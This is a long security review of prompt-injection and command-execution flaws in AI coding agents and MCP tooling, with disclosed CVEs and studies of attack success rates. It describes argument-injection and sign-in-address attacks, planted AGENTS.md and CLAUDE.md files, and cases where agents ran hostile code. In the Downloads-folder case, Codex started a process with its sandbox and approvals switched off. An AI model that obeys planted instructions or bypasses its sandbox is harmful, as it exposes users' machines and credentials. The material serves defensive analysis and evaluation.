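Even a strict allowlist of commands can still let an attacker run code. Many agents ask a person before running most commands but run a few familiar ones automatically, such as those for searching files or viewing a project's history. In October 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, which shows that an attacker could run code on three popular agents without triggering a request for approval. The firm could not name the agents because the vendors were still dealing with its reports.

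The agents checked the name of each command but did not fully check its arguments. Common programs have hundreds of options between them, and some of these options start another program or write a file. In an argument injection attack, an attacker who controls the options can make a harmless-looking search program start a program of the attacker's choice. Most such agents run commands without a shell, but this does not prevent argument injection, which needs only one command.

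The first agent allowed the command that runs a project's tests. That command has an option that sets which program runs the tests, and Trail of Bits used this option to start a shell that downloaded code from a server and ran it. Blocking outbound connections would have stopped the download, but the test command could still have started the shell.

The second agent had better defenses. Its developers had blocked well-known options for starting programs, and the agent was supposed to ask a person before creating a file. Trail of Bits found two approved commands whose options the developers had not restricted. One created a file on the host and the other executed it there, without using a network. The agent checked each command separately, but the harm came from combining them. Trail of Bits therefore recommends involving the user again when a series of tool calls looks suspicious.

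The third agent gave the model a separate tool for each task instead of a command line, and each tool's own code assembled the command. Trail of Bits calls this design a facade. The file-search tool added the model's search term to the command without marking it as a search term, so the command treated a term that looked like an option as an option. The attack on this agent also ran a local file and needed no network.

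Developers can fix the third agent's flaw by putting a separator, usually two hyphens, before the model's text. Many programs treat everything after the separator as plain values, so the text can't become an option. Trail of Bits considers a facade with this protection significantly better than a list of approved commands, but less safe than a sandbox. It calls a list without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed", and its three examples support that. Reviewing every option of every approved program is a lot of work, and new versions can add options.

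Trail of Bits typed its prompts directly to the agents. It says the same prompts also work when placed in code comments, repositories or log output, but describes no separate tests of this. These indirect routes matter because a developer who types a harmful prompt into their own agent attacks only themselves. The underlying weakness is still well supported. Trail of Bits notes that Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had published a command injection flaw in Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, two months earlier.

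### Severity scores and actual use

The official scores for these flaws vary more than their consequences do. GitHub, which issued the CVE entries for both Semantic Kernel flaws, scored each 10 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-2275* (2026) gives 9.6 for the C-function flaw in CrewAI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave the MS-Agent flaw only 6.5, or "medium", according to GCVE's *Command injection vulnerability in ModelScope's ms-agent* (2026). CISA assumed limited damage to the secrecy and integrity of data and none to availability, which is hard to reconcile with an attacker running any command that the agent's account allows. Someone who patched in order of score might leave MS-Agent until last, although it is the only one of these frameworks with no announced fix.

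The scores also measure possible harm rather than actual use by attackers. An automated forecast called EPSS estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Its estimate for the MS-Agent flaw was about 2% in November 2026, which is low but higher than for roughly four in five catalogued flaws. The estimate for CVE-2026-2275 was below 1%, and OpenCVE records that it is not on CISA's list of flaws known to have been exploited.

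CISA recorded no exploitation of either Semantic Kernel flaw, but it made those assessments in February 2026, within days of the CVE entries. Attackers have had much more information since May, when Microsoft published its detailed account and a downloadable practice version of the vulnerable hotel finder. Microsoft advises anyone who ran a vulnerable version to look for signs of an earlier break-in, such as unexpected programs started by the agent, new files that run at sign-in, and unusual outbound connections. On a host without network access, those connections would be absent or appear only as blocked attempts, so investigators would depend more on the other signs.

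### Treating the model's arguments as the attacker's

Microsoft concludes from its two cases that "your LLM is not a security boundary". A security boundary is a point where a system reliably enforces who may do what, such as a password check or the wall of a sandbox. A model's resistance to prompt injection is too unreliable to count as one. Microsoft therefore tells developers to treat any argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

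Most tool-call arguments are harmless, but distrusting only those that contain text from a web page or another outside source would not be enough. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit influence, where pieces of the outside text appear in the model's output, from implicit influence, where the text affects the model's decision but none of it appears. For example, a web page might lead an agent to delete a folder whose name appears only in the user's own project, and nothing in the resulting tool call would match the page.

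Microsoft also says that the model "isn't the issue", because it is designed to turn language into tool calls. This is right about where the fix belongs, since the corrected hotel search is safe from this attack even if the model follows every injected prompt. But it understates the model's role in the attack, because the model's susceptibility to injected text was one of the two preconditions.

The rule has different requirements for different tools. For a narrow tool, ordinary code can check the argument before using it, for example by accepting only known cities or files in one folder. The developer should also ask whether the model needs the tool at all, since removing one label closed the download route in Semantic Kernel. For a tool that runs any command, the rule means assuming that the attacker has a command line on that machine. Checking the argument does little to limit such an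 attacker, so safety depends on what the tool's process can reach. Trail of Bits therefore recommends sandboxing as the main defense.

In Semantic Kernel, the faulty code was in the framework itself, so a developer could build a sensible hotel finder with the default settings and still be exposed. Upgrading the framework fixed the problem without any change to the application, whereas no equivalent upgrade exists for the MCP kits, where responsibility is disputed. By contrast, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found weaknesses that mostly had little to do with the choice of framework. It built the same application with CrewAI and with AutoGen, another agent framework, attacked both in the same ways, and traced most of the weaknesses to insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools in the application.

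*AgentLens* (2026) lists more code-injection CVEs from 2026, whose origins include README files, comments in retrieved code and replies from an MCP server. Its tests use 20 publicly recorded flaws with different root causes, all in a single agent, OpenClaw.

Checks on arguments can stop a value from becoming code or landing in the wrong place, but even perfect checks would not establish whether the user wanted the action. A valid email address can belong to the attacker, and a file in a permitted folder can be one the user wanted to keep. Confirming what the user wanted usually takes a permission rule or a person's approval.

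## Disclosed flaws opened by hostile servers, web pages and unauthenticated services

Agent software accepts sign-in addresses from remote MCP servers, requests from web pages, and messages from anyone who can reach a service it runs. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws that let attackers use such input to run commands on the host, in most cases without involving the model.

These flaws differ in the network connections an attack needs. Network rules usually depend on which side opens a connection, because data can flow both ways once it is open. There are three possibilities:

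- Outbound: a program on the host connects to another machine, such as a website or a remote MCP server. The attacker's material comes back in the reply.
- Inbound: another machine connects to a service on the host, such as the web interface of an agent platform.
- Loopback: one program on the host connects to another on the same host.

### A sign-in address that became a command

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent with more than 218,000 stars on GitHub, according to *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026). On 19 October 2026, Pillar Security disclosed a flaw in OpenCode that let a remote MCP server run commands on the computer of a developer who signed in to the server.

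Many remote servers use OAuth, a standard in which the user signs in on a web page and the application receives a token instead of the password. The server supplies the web address for the application to open. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) reports that on Windows, OpenCode passed this address to a helper package, which inserted it into a command for PowerShell, a command-line program. The helper did not mark the address as plain text, so PowerShell also ran any command hidden in it, with the developer's own access.

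The flaw affected versions 1.0.137 through 1.18.32 on Windows and on the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs inside Windows. On macOS and ordinary Linux, OpenCode opened the browser without a shell. The attack worked only if the developer had added the attacker's server and started the sign-in. After that, it needed no further click or approval.

A developer who checks a server only before adding it gets limited protection, because an attacker might later take over the server or acquire its domain name.

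OpenCode fixed the flaw by updating the helper package, called open, to a version that quotes the address correctly. It also added a check that accepts only addresses beginning with HTTP or HTTPS, a common defense that doesn't stop this attack because an ordinary HTTPS address can carry the command. Someone had reported the package's behavior on Windows as a risk in 2023, but OpenCode was still using an older release. Pillar recommends that developers avoid the shell and pass the address to the browser as a separate argument.

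### A quiet fix and a disputed boundary

Pillar reported the flaw privately on 29 August, and Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed it in version 1.18.33 on 28 September. Anomaly described the change as a refactor, a reorganization of code that should not alter what it does. It did not mention a security flaw in the release notes, publish an advisory or request a CVE. Vulnerability scanners rely on such records and won't flag the old versions, so companies have to check the version number themselves.

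Anomaly's security policy places user-configured MCP servers "outside our trust boundary". This is reasonable for a local server, which runs code on the host as soon as it starts. But a remote server is only supposed to send data, and a developer who adds one has not agreed to let it run programs. MCP's security policy accepts reports of flaws that an attacker can exploit over a remote connection.

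Pillar's proposed severity score of 9.8 out of 10 looks a little high, because a score that high normally means the victim doesn't have to do anything, and here the developer has to start a sign-in. The flaw was still serious enough to deserve an advisory, and users could reasonably have expected one because Anomaly has published advisories for other code-execution flaws in OpenCode this year.

### The same mistake in other clients

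The OpenCode flaw closely resembles one from the previous year in mcp-remote. This connector lets AI applications that support only local MCP servers use remote ones, according to SC Media's *Critical mcp-remote flaw could enable RCE when connecting AI clients*. *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), from the software security company JFrog, reports that versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 let a malicious server run a command through its sign-in address (CVE-2025-6514). JFrog scored the flaw 9.6. SC Media also reports that a local attacker who intercepted the connection could exploit it.

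Blackcastle's *CVE-2025-6514* traces the flaw to the same `open` package and gives 0.1.16 as the fixed version of mcp-remote. Checking the type of address would have stopped JFrog's published example but not Pillar's attack on OpenCode, so a developer who added only that check after the mcp-remote case could still have been vulnerable.

In September 2025, Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* reported that connecting to a malicious MCP server through Claude Code or Gemini CLI could give an attacker control of the user's computer. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* explains that desktop and command-line clients are prone to this because they have to start a browser on the host to finish signing in. Some programming languages include a generally safe function for opening the browser, but developers often use a third-party package instead.

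All these attacks need an outbound connection, because the client has to contact the server to receive the sign-in address. A complete ban on outbound connections would prevent them. An allowlist is less reliable, since a developer who uses a server has good reason to list it, and a hijacked server may keep its listed address. Once the sign-in address has arrived, the hidden command can run without a network. An air gap would keep out servers on the internet, but a hijacked MCP server inside the isolated network could still send a harmful sign-in address.

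### AutoJack: from a web page to a local service

Developer tools often run a small service on the loopback address and rely on that address for protection, because other machines cannot connect to it directly. In June 2026, Microsoft described AutoJack, an attack that bypasses this protection when an agent on the same computer browses the web. The target was AutoGen Studio, a prototyping interface where developers assemble agents and attach MCP servers.

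To demonstrate the attack, Microsoft built an agent that summarizes web pages and ran it on the same computer as AutoGen Studio. A user gave the agent the address of a malicious page. When the agent's browser loaded the page, a script in the page connected to AutoGen Studio over loopback and made it start the calculator program under the developer's account.

In this test, the model only had to open the page the user had asked about, not obey any planted text. An attacker could also use prompt injection to send the agent to the page, for example through a comment on a legitimate news site.

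Microsoft identified three weaknesses in AutoGen Studio:

- Its MCP service accepted connections that appeared to come from a local page, and the agent's browser passed this check.
- The login system skipped the MCP service. The developers had expected the service to perform its own check, but it had none, so turning on login for the rest of AutoGen Studio didn't help.
- The service took the command for starting an MCP server from the connection request and ran it without checking it against a list of permitted programs.

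Microsoft doesn't fully explain how the page passed the first check. It writes that anything the agent loads "inherits the localhost identity" but doesn't say how. A browser normally labels such a request with the site the page came from, even when the browser runs on the developer's own computer, so the label should have named the attacker's site. Without that explanation, it is unclear whether a stricter version of the check would have stopped the page. A login requirement would be a sounder defense, because an agent's code-running tool can also connect to the service and isn't bound by a browser's rules.

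In the corrected version, AutoGen Studio stores the server settings itself before the connection opens and refuses any connection that doesn't match a stored entry. Requests to the MCP service also go through the normal login check. Developers who build AutoGen Studio from source need commit b047730 or later. Microsoft advises makers of similar tools to add an allowlist of the programs that may start as MCP servers.

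Microsoft says the vulnerable service never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, so the flaw exposed only people who built the software from source during a limited period. To confirm this, Microsoft searched the current published release, 0.4.2.2, and did not find the service.

That is good evidence about 0.4.2.2, but not about every build. PyPI can also carry pre-release versions, which the standard installer normally skips unless the user requests them, and Microsoft doesn't mention checking those. Microsoft also says in its post that the faulty login exemption is "in the version on PyPI", which conflicts with its own search. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed by browsing untrusted websites* that Microsoft had fixed the problem in time. That seems right for people who installed 0.4.2.2, but anyone who installed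 a pre-release would need to check whether it contains the MCP service.

### The user's own browser

A web page can also reach a local service through the developer's ordinary browser, without an agent. MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers, was exposed in this way. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* describes the tool as a web interface for the developer with a proxy behind it. According to GitLab, versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the two, so anyone whose request reached the proxy could make it launch a command (CVE-2025-49596).

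Tenable, whose researchers found the flaw in MCP Inspector, says that just visiting a malicious website could fully compromise a developer's computer. At the time, developers were downloading the tool more than 38,000 times a week. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.4 and calls it one of the first critical RCE flaws in Anthropic's MCP software. OX Security found a similar flaw in GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), where a malicious page could execute a command on a computer running the program locally.

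Two OpenCode flaws disclosed in 2026 let websites run code on a developer's machine. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026), versions before 1.0.216 automatically started a local web service that required no login, and any website could use it to run commands. *Discovering and exploiting a remote code execution vulnerability in OpenCode (GHSA-632h-h47v-g4x4)* (Tafani-Dereeper, September 2026) describes a flaw in the local service's upgrade function, which passed the requested version number to a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software. The package manager also accepted a web address in place of a number, so a malicious page could make OpenCode install the attacker's package, which ran code during installation. The attack worked only if OpenCode's service was running and the developer had installed OpenCode through one of three package managers.

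Before sending certain requests to another site or service, browsers check whether it accepts requests from the page's origin. Recent versions of Chrome, Firefox and Edge also ask the user before a website contacts a service on the same computer. But neither protection currently applies when the whole browser tab navigates to a new address, and Tafani-Dereeper's attack used that exception. The local service therefore has to check who is making the request itself.

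### Why outbound rules miss loopback traffic

AutoJack and the browser attacks each use two connections. The browser first connects outward to load the malicious page, and the page then contacts the local service over loopback. If the whole host has no outbound connections, the browser cannot load a page from the internet, so the attack cannot start. Behind an air gap, the page would have to come from inside the isolated network.

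Narrower restrictions are less dependable. A network ban that covers only the process running the agent's commands doesn't stop the user's browser from opening a page. If the ban also covered the OpenCode service, it might block a later step, such as the package download in the OpenCode upgrade attack.

Most outbound rules do not block loopback traffic, which never leaves the computer and which many ordinary programs need, for example to reach a local database. If a malicious page has loaded, the loopback connection that starts the attacker's program will usually get through. A firewall log of outside connections might show only a visit to a website.

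Microsoft recommends keeping AutoGen Studio on the loopback address and blocking connections from other machines. This is sensible but wouldn't stop AutoJack, because that attack connects from the same machine. Microsoft also suggests running the agent's browser under a different user account, in a container or in a virtual machine. The container and the virtual machine are better suited, because each normally has its own loopback address. User accounts on one computer normally share a loopback address, so a separate account would not by itself stop the page from reaching the service.

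### Langflow: a service open to anyone

Langflow is an open-source platform for building agents and automated workflows. Users can add components containing their own Python code, which the server runs. Anyone who can edit a workflow can therefore run code on the server by design, so the server relies on its login to keep strangers out.

For a long time, Langflow's default settings gave every visitor the rights of a superuser, an account with full control, without requiring a real login. According to a comment in the code, this feature, called automatic login, "should only be used in development environments".

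In OX Security's attack on Langflow, part of its April 2026 disclosure, the attacker obtained a token through automatic login, then added a local MCP server with a startup command of their choice. OX listed all versions as affected, and the finding had no CVE of its own.

IBM, which handles vulnerability reports for Langflow, has since published a series of related fixes. The closest to OX's finding is in a 2 July bulletin, which reported that Langflow did not fully check MCP settings files before starting the programs they named (IBM, 2026). Exploiting that flaw required an account, but automatic login could let anyone exploit such a flaw. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* describes a case in which a component that was supposed to restrict Python code left the language's built-in functions available, and automatic login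 let strangers use the component.

Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) describes another attack that combines two flaws. Automatic login supplied a superuser token, and a flaw in a function for checking code let anyone with that token run Python on the server. The combined attack has its own number, CVE-2026-9198. IBM only partly fixed the automatic login flaw in version 1.10.1.

The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) describes four more flaws, which IBM published in a bulletin on 28 October. They affect every release from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8. The table lists them with the earlier flaws in the login and the MCP settings, and one that IBM disclosed in December.

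| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Account needed? | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-7755 | Run code through MCP settings that Langflow had not fully checked | Yes | 1.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-9103 | Gain full control through automatic login | No | 1.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-93680 | Bypass the login | No | 1.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-110186 | Run any code on the server | No | 1.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-110193 | Make Langflow's AI assistant write or submit code that runs system commands | Yes | 1.13.0 |
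| CVE-2026-110192 | Obtain poorly protected credentials | Yes | 1.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-127067 | Read or alter data, or disrupt the service | Yes | 1.13.1 |

Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains how an attacker can combine the two October flaws that need no account. The attacker gets a superuser session through automatic login, then uses Langflow's MCP service to list its tools for editing and running workflows. With those tools, the attacker can add a component containing Python code and have the server run it. Langflow acts here as an MCP server, offering its workflows to other AI applications, whereas in OX's attack it was a client that started a server.

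The public testing tool Metasploit includes a module for the login bypass, but the module only lists the available tools and does not run code. Its author tested it on version 1.8.4 with automatic login turned on. IBM doesn't say in its bulletin whether servers with automatic login turned off are also vulnerable, so turning it off is not a confirmed substitute for upgrading.

Langflow released versions 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 on 22 October, but only 1.13.0 contains the October fixes, so an operator could wrongly assume that 1.12.8 is patched. Version 1.13.0 also turns automatic login off by default. This change may improve future security more than any single fix, because automatic login made several other flaws easy to exploit.

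According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026), the flaw disclosed on 3 December also affects 1.13.0, so operators now need 1.13.1 or later. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to treat the stored keys for models and databases as stolen and replace them. Upgrading doesn't invalidate keys an attacker has already copied. The advice is prudent because Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported on 1 September that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-0768, another Langflow flaw that requires no login.

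### Inbound requests under an outbound ban

These attacks on Langflow, like the web-form attacks on other agent platforms, arrive as inbound requests, so blocking outbound connections doesn't stop them. A typical firewall also lets the server reply over the same connection, because web services couldn't work otherwise. That reply may carry the output of the attacker's program, including stored keys, back to the attacker.

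The ban on outbound connections would still limit some of what an attacker could do next. In OX's attack on GPT Researcher, for example, the command opened a reverse shell, in which the victim's computer connects to the attacker's and waits for further commands. The ban would block that connection, although the first command would already have run. On a service like Langflow, however, the attacker could send each new command in another inbound request.

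Keeping strangers out requires restricting inbound connections, a working login, or preferably both. Trent notes that many MCP servers listen on all of a computer's network addresses by default, which lets other machines connect, and recommends listening only on the loopback address unless there is a deliberate reason not to. That would protect a personal copy of Langflow from direct connections by other machines. A shared server has to accept connections from its users, so it depends on the login and rules about which machines may connect. Even a personal copy needs a login, because a web page or an agent on the same computer may still reach it over loopback.

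## Experiments on how often planted text leads an agent to run code

Several of the attacks described so far work only if a model acts on planted text. To measure how often that happens, researchers put text where an agent will read it, give the agent an ordinary task and record whether it follows the planted instructions. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which it does.

The rate at which planted text leads an agent to run code is hard to interpret without the details of the trial. Text that works on one model may fail on another, or work only when the agent can run commands without approval. A rate from ten runs is much less precise than one from a thousand. Trials also need a comparison, such as the same task without the planted text, because the agent might have run the code anyway.

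### A hostile program in a library under review

Many organizations now use coding agents to check software for security flaws. On 8 July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, published an attack on two such agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

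The researchers planted text and a hostile program in a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up places and addresses. They put this copy on the computer where the agent ran and asked the agent to test the copy's security. The agent read the planted text, assumed the program was part of the review, and ran it.

The library was already on the machine when the trial began, so the agent didn't have to download the program, and the program could start without an outside connection. The brief suggests that an attacker could tamper with a package that developers download, as has happened to other open-source software. The trial did not test that step, because the researchers copied the files themselves.

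Claude Code ran in "auto-mode" with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and Codex ran in "auto-review" mode with GPT-5.5. In both modes, a classifier, an AI system that judges whether an action is safe, handles some of the approvals a person would otherwise give. Anthropic and OpenAI offer these modes as a safer choice than letting the agent run everything without approval. The attack therefore had to get past the classifier as well as the model.

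The AI Now Institute says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but it doesn't report the number of runs, a success rate or a comparison condition. The brief is good evidence that the attack can work on all four models, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

The researchers did not report a rate, but the attack they designed for Sonnet 4.6 worked unchanged on the other models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the official library, and Opus 4.8 noticed another discrepancy, but both ran the program anyway.

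The brief describes the task as merely reviewing source code, but the researchers' request used the phrase "security testing", which can reasonably include running a project's own tests. A comparison would have been especially useful here, because an agent told only to read the code might have run the program less often.

The brief also argues that sandboxes are not a dependable defense, and cites earlier flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. The trial did not test this claim, because the attack stopped once the program had run and did not try to escape a sandbox.

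### Planted instruction files

Many coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md when they start. Developers use it to tell an agent how to work on a project, so agents treat its contents as instructions. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a hostile AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file contained instructions for the agent to install a malicious package. The company, which sells monitoring for AI agents, says its software blocked the installation before any code ran.

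Forever Security showed that a website can save such a file to Downloads by itself, but David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that nobody knows whether the real attacker placed the file this way. The attack also requires the user to start an agent in that folder.

Forever Security then ran the attacker's own file in an isolated virtual machine. Codex added a local MCP server to its settings, with a startup command that installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions in any folder would also run the command.

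In *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Markovic (2026) reports that Codex "ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts" in the company's tests. Most of the tests, however, used a harmless program that opens the calculator in place of the malware, and the company ran the real package only once. The 90% therefore measures how often Codex ran the attacker's command. The real package might have done little on the customer's computer. David reports that the campaign behind it targets Windows, yet the planted file relied on a program that comes with macOS.

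Codex's sandbox initially blocked the network access that the installation needed. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that Codex then started another process with its approvals and sandbox switched off, and quotes the company as saying that the model wrote this setting itself. David, however, writes that the planted file included an instruction to use it. If the model came up with the setting, Codex bypassed a restriction without being told to, which is more worrying than following an instruction to remove one.

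For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md with an instruction to change a setting so that the agent's requests would go to a server they controlled. Those requests carry the user's login token, which an attacker could use to take over the account. Claude Code made the change in about half the attempts, although it normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses. According to KIberblick, code ran in the same session in about a fifth of cases.

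The 90% and 50% figures don't show that Codex is nearly twice as easy to attack, because they come from tests with different files and are for different outcomes. The one-in-five figure for Claude Code is more comparable to the Codex result because it also concerns running code, but it still comes from a different file.

KIberblick reports all three figures without giving the number of attempts or the model versions. Markovic remarks that a short request to install a package gets a refusal, which would mean the rest of the file made a difference, but gives no rate.

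### Why rates differ so much between trials

Three papers from August to October 2026 tested the same products more systematically. *CARI* (2026) compares Codex and Claude Code with mini-swe-agent, a minimal coding agent, using the same models and planted text. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) runs a fixed set of attacks against several agents. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) varies the task and the wording of the user's request, with about 40 runs for each combination. The table gives the main results, and its ranges for *Beyond the Payload* cover three tasks with the study's standard wording.

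| Trial | Agent | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CARI* | mini-swe-agent | GPT-5.4-mini | 84.7% |
| *CARI* | Codex | GPT-5.4-mini | 61.3% |
| *CARI* | mini-swe-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% |
| *CARI* | Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Codex | GPT-5.4 | 23.3% |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | Codex | GPT-5.4 | 10.0–51.3% |
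| *Beyond the Payload* | Codex | GPT-5.5 | 17.5–45.0% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | OpenCode | GPT-5.4 | 5.6–17.1% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6–12.5% |

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 appears twice, at 58.7% and 16.7%. The product and model are the same, so most of the gap probably comes from the attacks and tasks the researchers chose, and a single number can't describe how vulnerable an agent is.

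The software around the model also affects how often it follows planted text. In one task, GPT-5.4 did so in 51.3% of runs in Codex but only 11.8% in OpenCode. In *CARI*, attacks on both models succeeded less often in a commercial product than in the minimal agent, but more than half still succeeded.

The average in *CARI* covers attacks with very different success rates. Both products installed an untrusted package in at least 93% of runs, and a package can run code during installation. Neither product ever followed the planted instructions to add the attacker's login key or change file permissions. *CARI* notes that the failed attacks mostly contained openly security-related commands, so the agents may have reacted to the wording rather than the danger of the action.

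The location of planted text can also affect how often an agent acts on it. In *AutoRedClaw*, Codex carried out the attacker's action in well over half of 30 cases when the text was in AGENTS.md, its instruction file, compared with 23.3% for ordinary planted text. This is unsurprising because Codex gives the instruction file more authority.

A low attack success rate can also reflect an agent that completes fewer tasks of any kind. In the ordinary cases in *AutoRedClaw*, Claude Code completed 36.7% of the users' own tasks while under attack, and Codex completed 70.0%. Comparisons of their security should therefore include task completion rates as well as attack success rates.

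The user's phrasing also affected the results. When asked to set up a project's software environment, Codex with GPT-5.4 followed the planted text in 17.5% of runs if the request was terse and 37.5% if it was vague and contained typos. But each combination was run only 40 times, so a measured rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 40%.

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested planted text in GitHub issues, where users report bugs and request changes. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time across 696 variants. But all the variants came from six original issues in two projects, so the result shows more about those six than about issues in general.

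### Does MCP make planted text more effective?

In a January 2026 study, Maloyan and Namiot tried to measure the effect of MCP itself using 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 710 from two existing collections, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote 137 for features specific to MCP. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are now old models.

The agent could reach each tool in one of two ways, through an MCP server or by a direct function call. The planted text, the way of prompting the model and the network delay were the same in both conditions. The difference in success rates should then show what MCP adds:

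- Planted text in a file or other data source succeeded in 31.2% of cases without MCP and 47.8% with it.
- Manipulated replies from a tool succeeded in 28.4% and 52.1%.
- Attacks that spread from one server's output to another server's tools succeeded in 19.7% and 61.3%.

Overall, attack success doubled from 26.4% to 52.8%, as noted earlier. The paper's abstract gives the increase from MCP as 23–41%, but those figures are percentage points, and the range omits the smallest increase, 16.6 points.

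The totals also don't quite match the results for the individual attack types. Any mix of the three attack types that averages 26.4% without MCP would average at least 53.4% with it. A fourth type, in which a server requests text from the client's model, could only raise that average, since it succeeded 67.2% of the time. The discrepancy is small, but it suggests the two totals cover different mixes of attacks. The fourth type has no counterpart outside MCP, so the study has no baseline for it.

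The bigger difficulty is that a model receives only the text the client assembles, not the protocol itself. Identical text in both conditions should have produced the same results, apart from chance. The increase must therefore come largely from what the client passes to the model and how it presents it, both of which a client's developer can change without changing MCP. The paper doesn't show the text the models received in each condition, so a reader can't tell what caused the increase.

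The study's results support this. When the researchers added one sentence telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, the success rate of attacks between servers fell from 61.3% to 47.2%. Blocking all transfers between servers cut the rate to 8.7%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 94.2% to 61.8%.

Maloyan and Namiot also propose an extension to MCP that identifies where each message came from and asks the user before data moves between servers. They report that it reduced the overall attack success rate to 12.4% and the rate for attacks between servers to 8.7%. However, 8.7% is also their figure for blocking all transfers, while their figure for asking the user is 31.7%, so the reported benefit of the extension may be too high.

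The comparison is still useful evidence about complete systems. When one connected server was hostile, the attack success rate rose from 47.8% with a single server to 78.3% with five, which is a good reason to connect only the servers a task needs. But successful attacks include stealing data and hijacking the agent in other ways, so the 52.8% figure is not a rate of code execution. The paper also doesn't report permission settings, the number of runs per scenario or a margin of error.

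### Rates for newer models

AI developers also test their own models for prompt injection. Anthropic publishes its results in system cards, the documents that describe its testing of a new model. In February 2026, VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only AI developer publishing such numbers. Much of the evidence on newer models therefore comes from a company assessing its own products.

The results have improved quickly. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in the June 2026 card, attacks on coding agents had success rates of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The tests used an adaptive attacker, which changes its text after a failure, and allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

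Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in its 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has since released newer models, so the summer figures don't describe its latest ones. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 again includes a section on prompt injection.

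*The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (2026), an independent test from July, is less reassuring. It describes ten runs in which the user asked only for a summary of a simple software project. In two runs the agent inspected the attacker's program carefully and refused to execute it, and in four runs safety classifiers triggered. But the attack could still lead Claude Code to execute untrusted code without asking. The author judged Fable 5 probably more robust than Opus 4.8, which ran the code more reliably.

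This result is consistent with the 0.41%. The author built an attack for one setup and kept working on it, whereas the system card reports a rate over a collection of scenarios. The AI Now Institute's attack likewise worked on Opus 4.8, even though that model's rate in Anthropic's coding test was 2.09%. An attack that the test did not include can still succeed often when the average across known attacks is low.

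### How a low rate adds up

An attacker can usually try more than once, either by writing new text or by putting the same text where many agents will read it. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 attempts.

But real attempts aren't fully independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The formula predicts about 86% after only ten. Attempts probably almost always fail in some scenarios and soon succeed in others, so repetition helps the attacker less than the formula suggests. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

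In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. Repeated attempts also did little to raise the success rate against another model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of its system card, reports a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt across 19 scenarios and a rate still close to zero after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after 100 would have been nearly 10%.

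The single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to long-run risk. A developer who expects persistent attackers needs a rate measured over many attempts, in a setting like their own. The 2.0% for Opus 5 covers 15 attempts, but an attacker who can automate the work could make many more.

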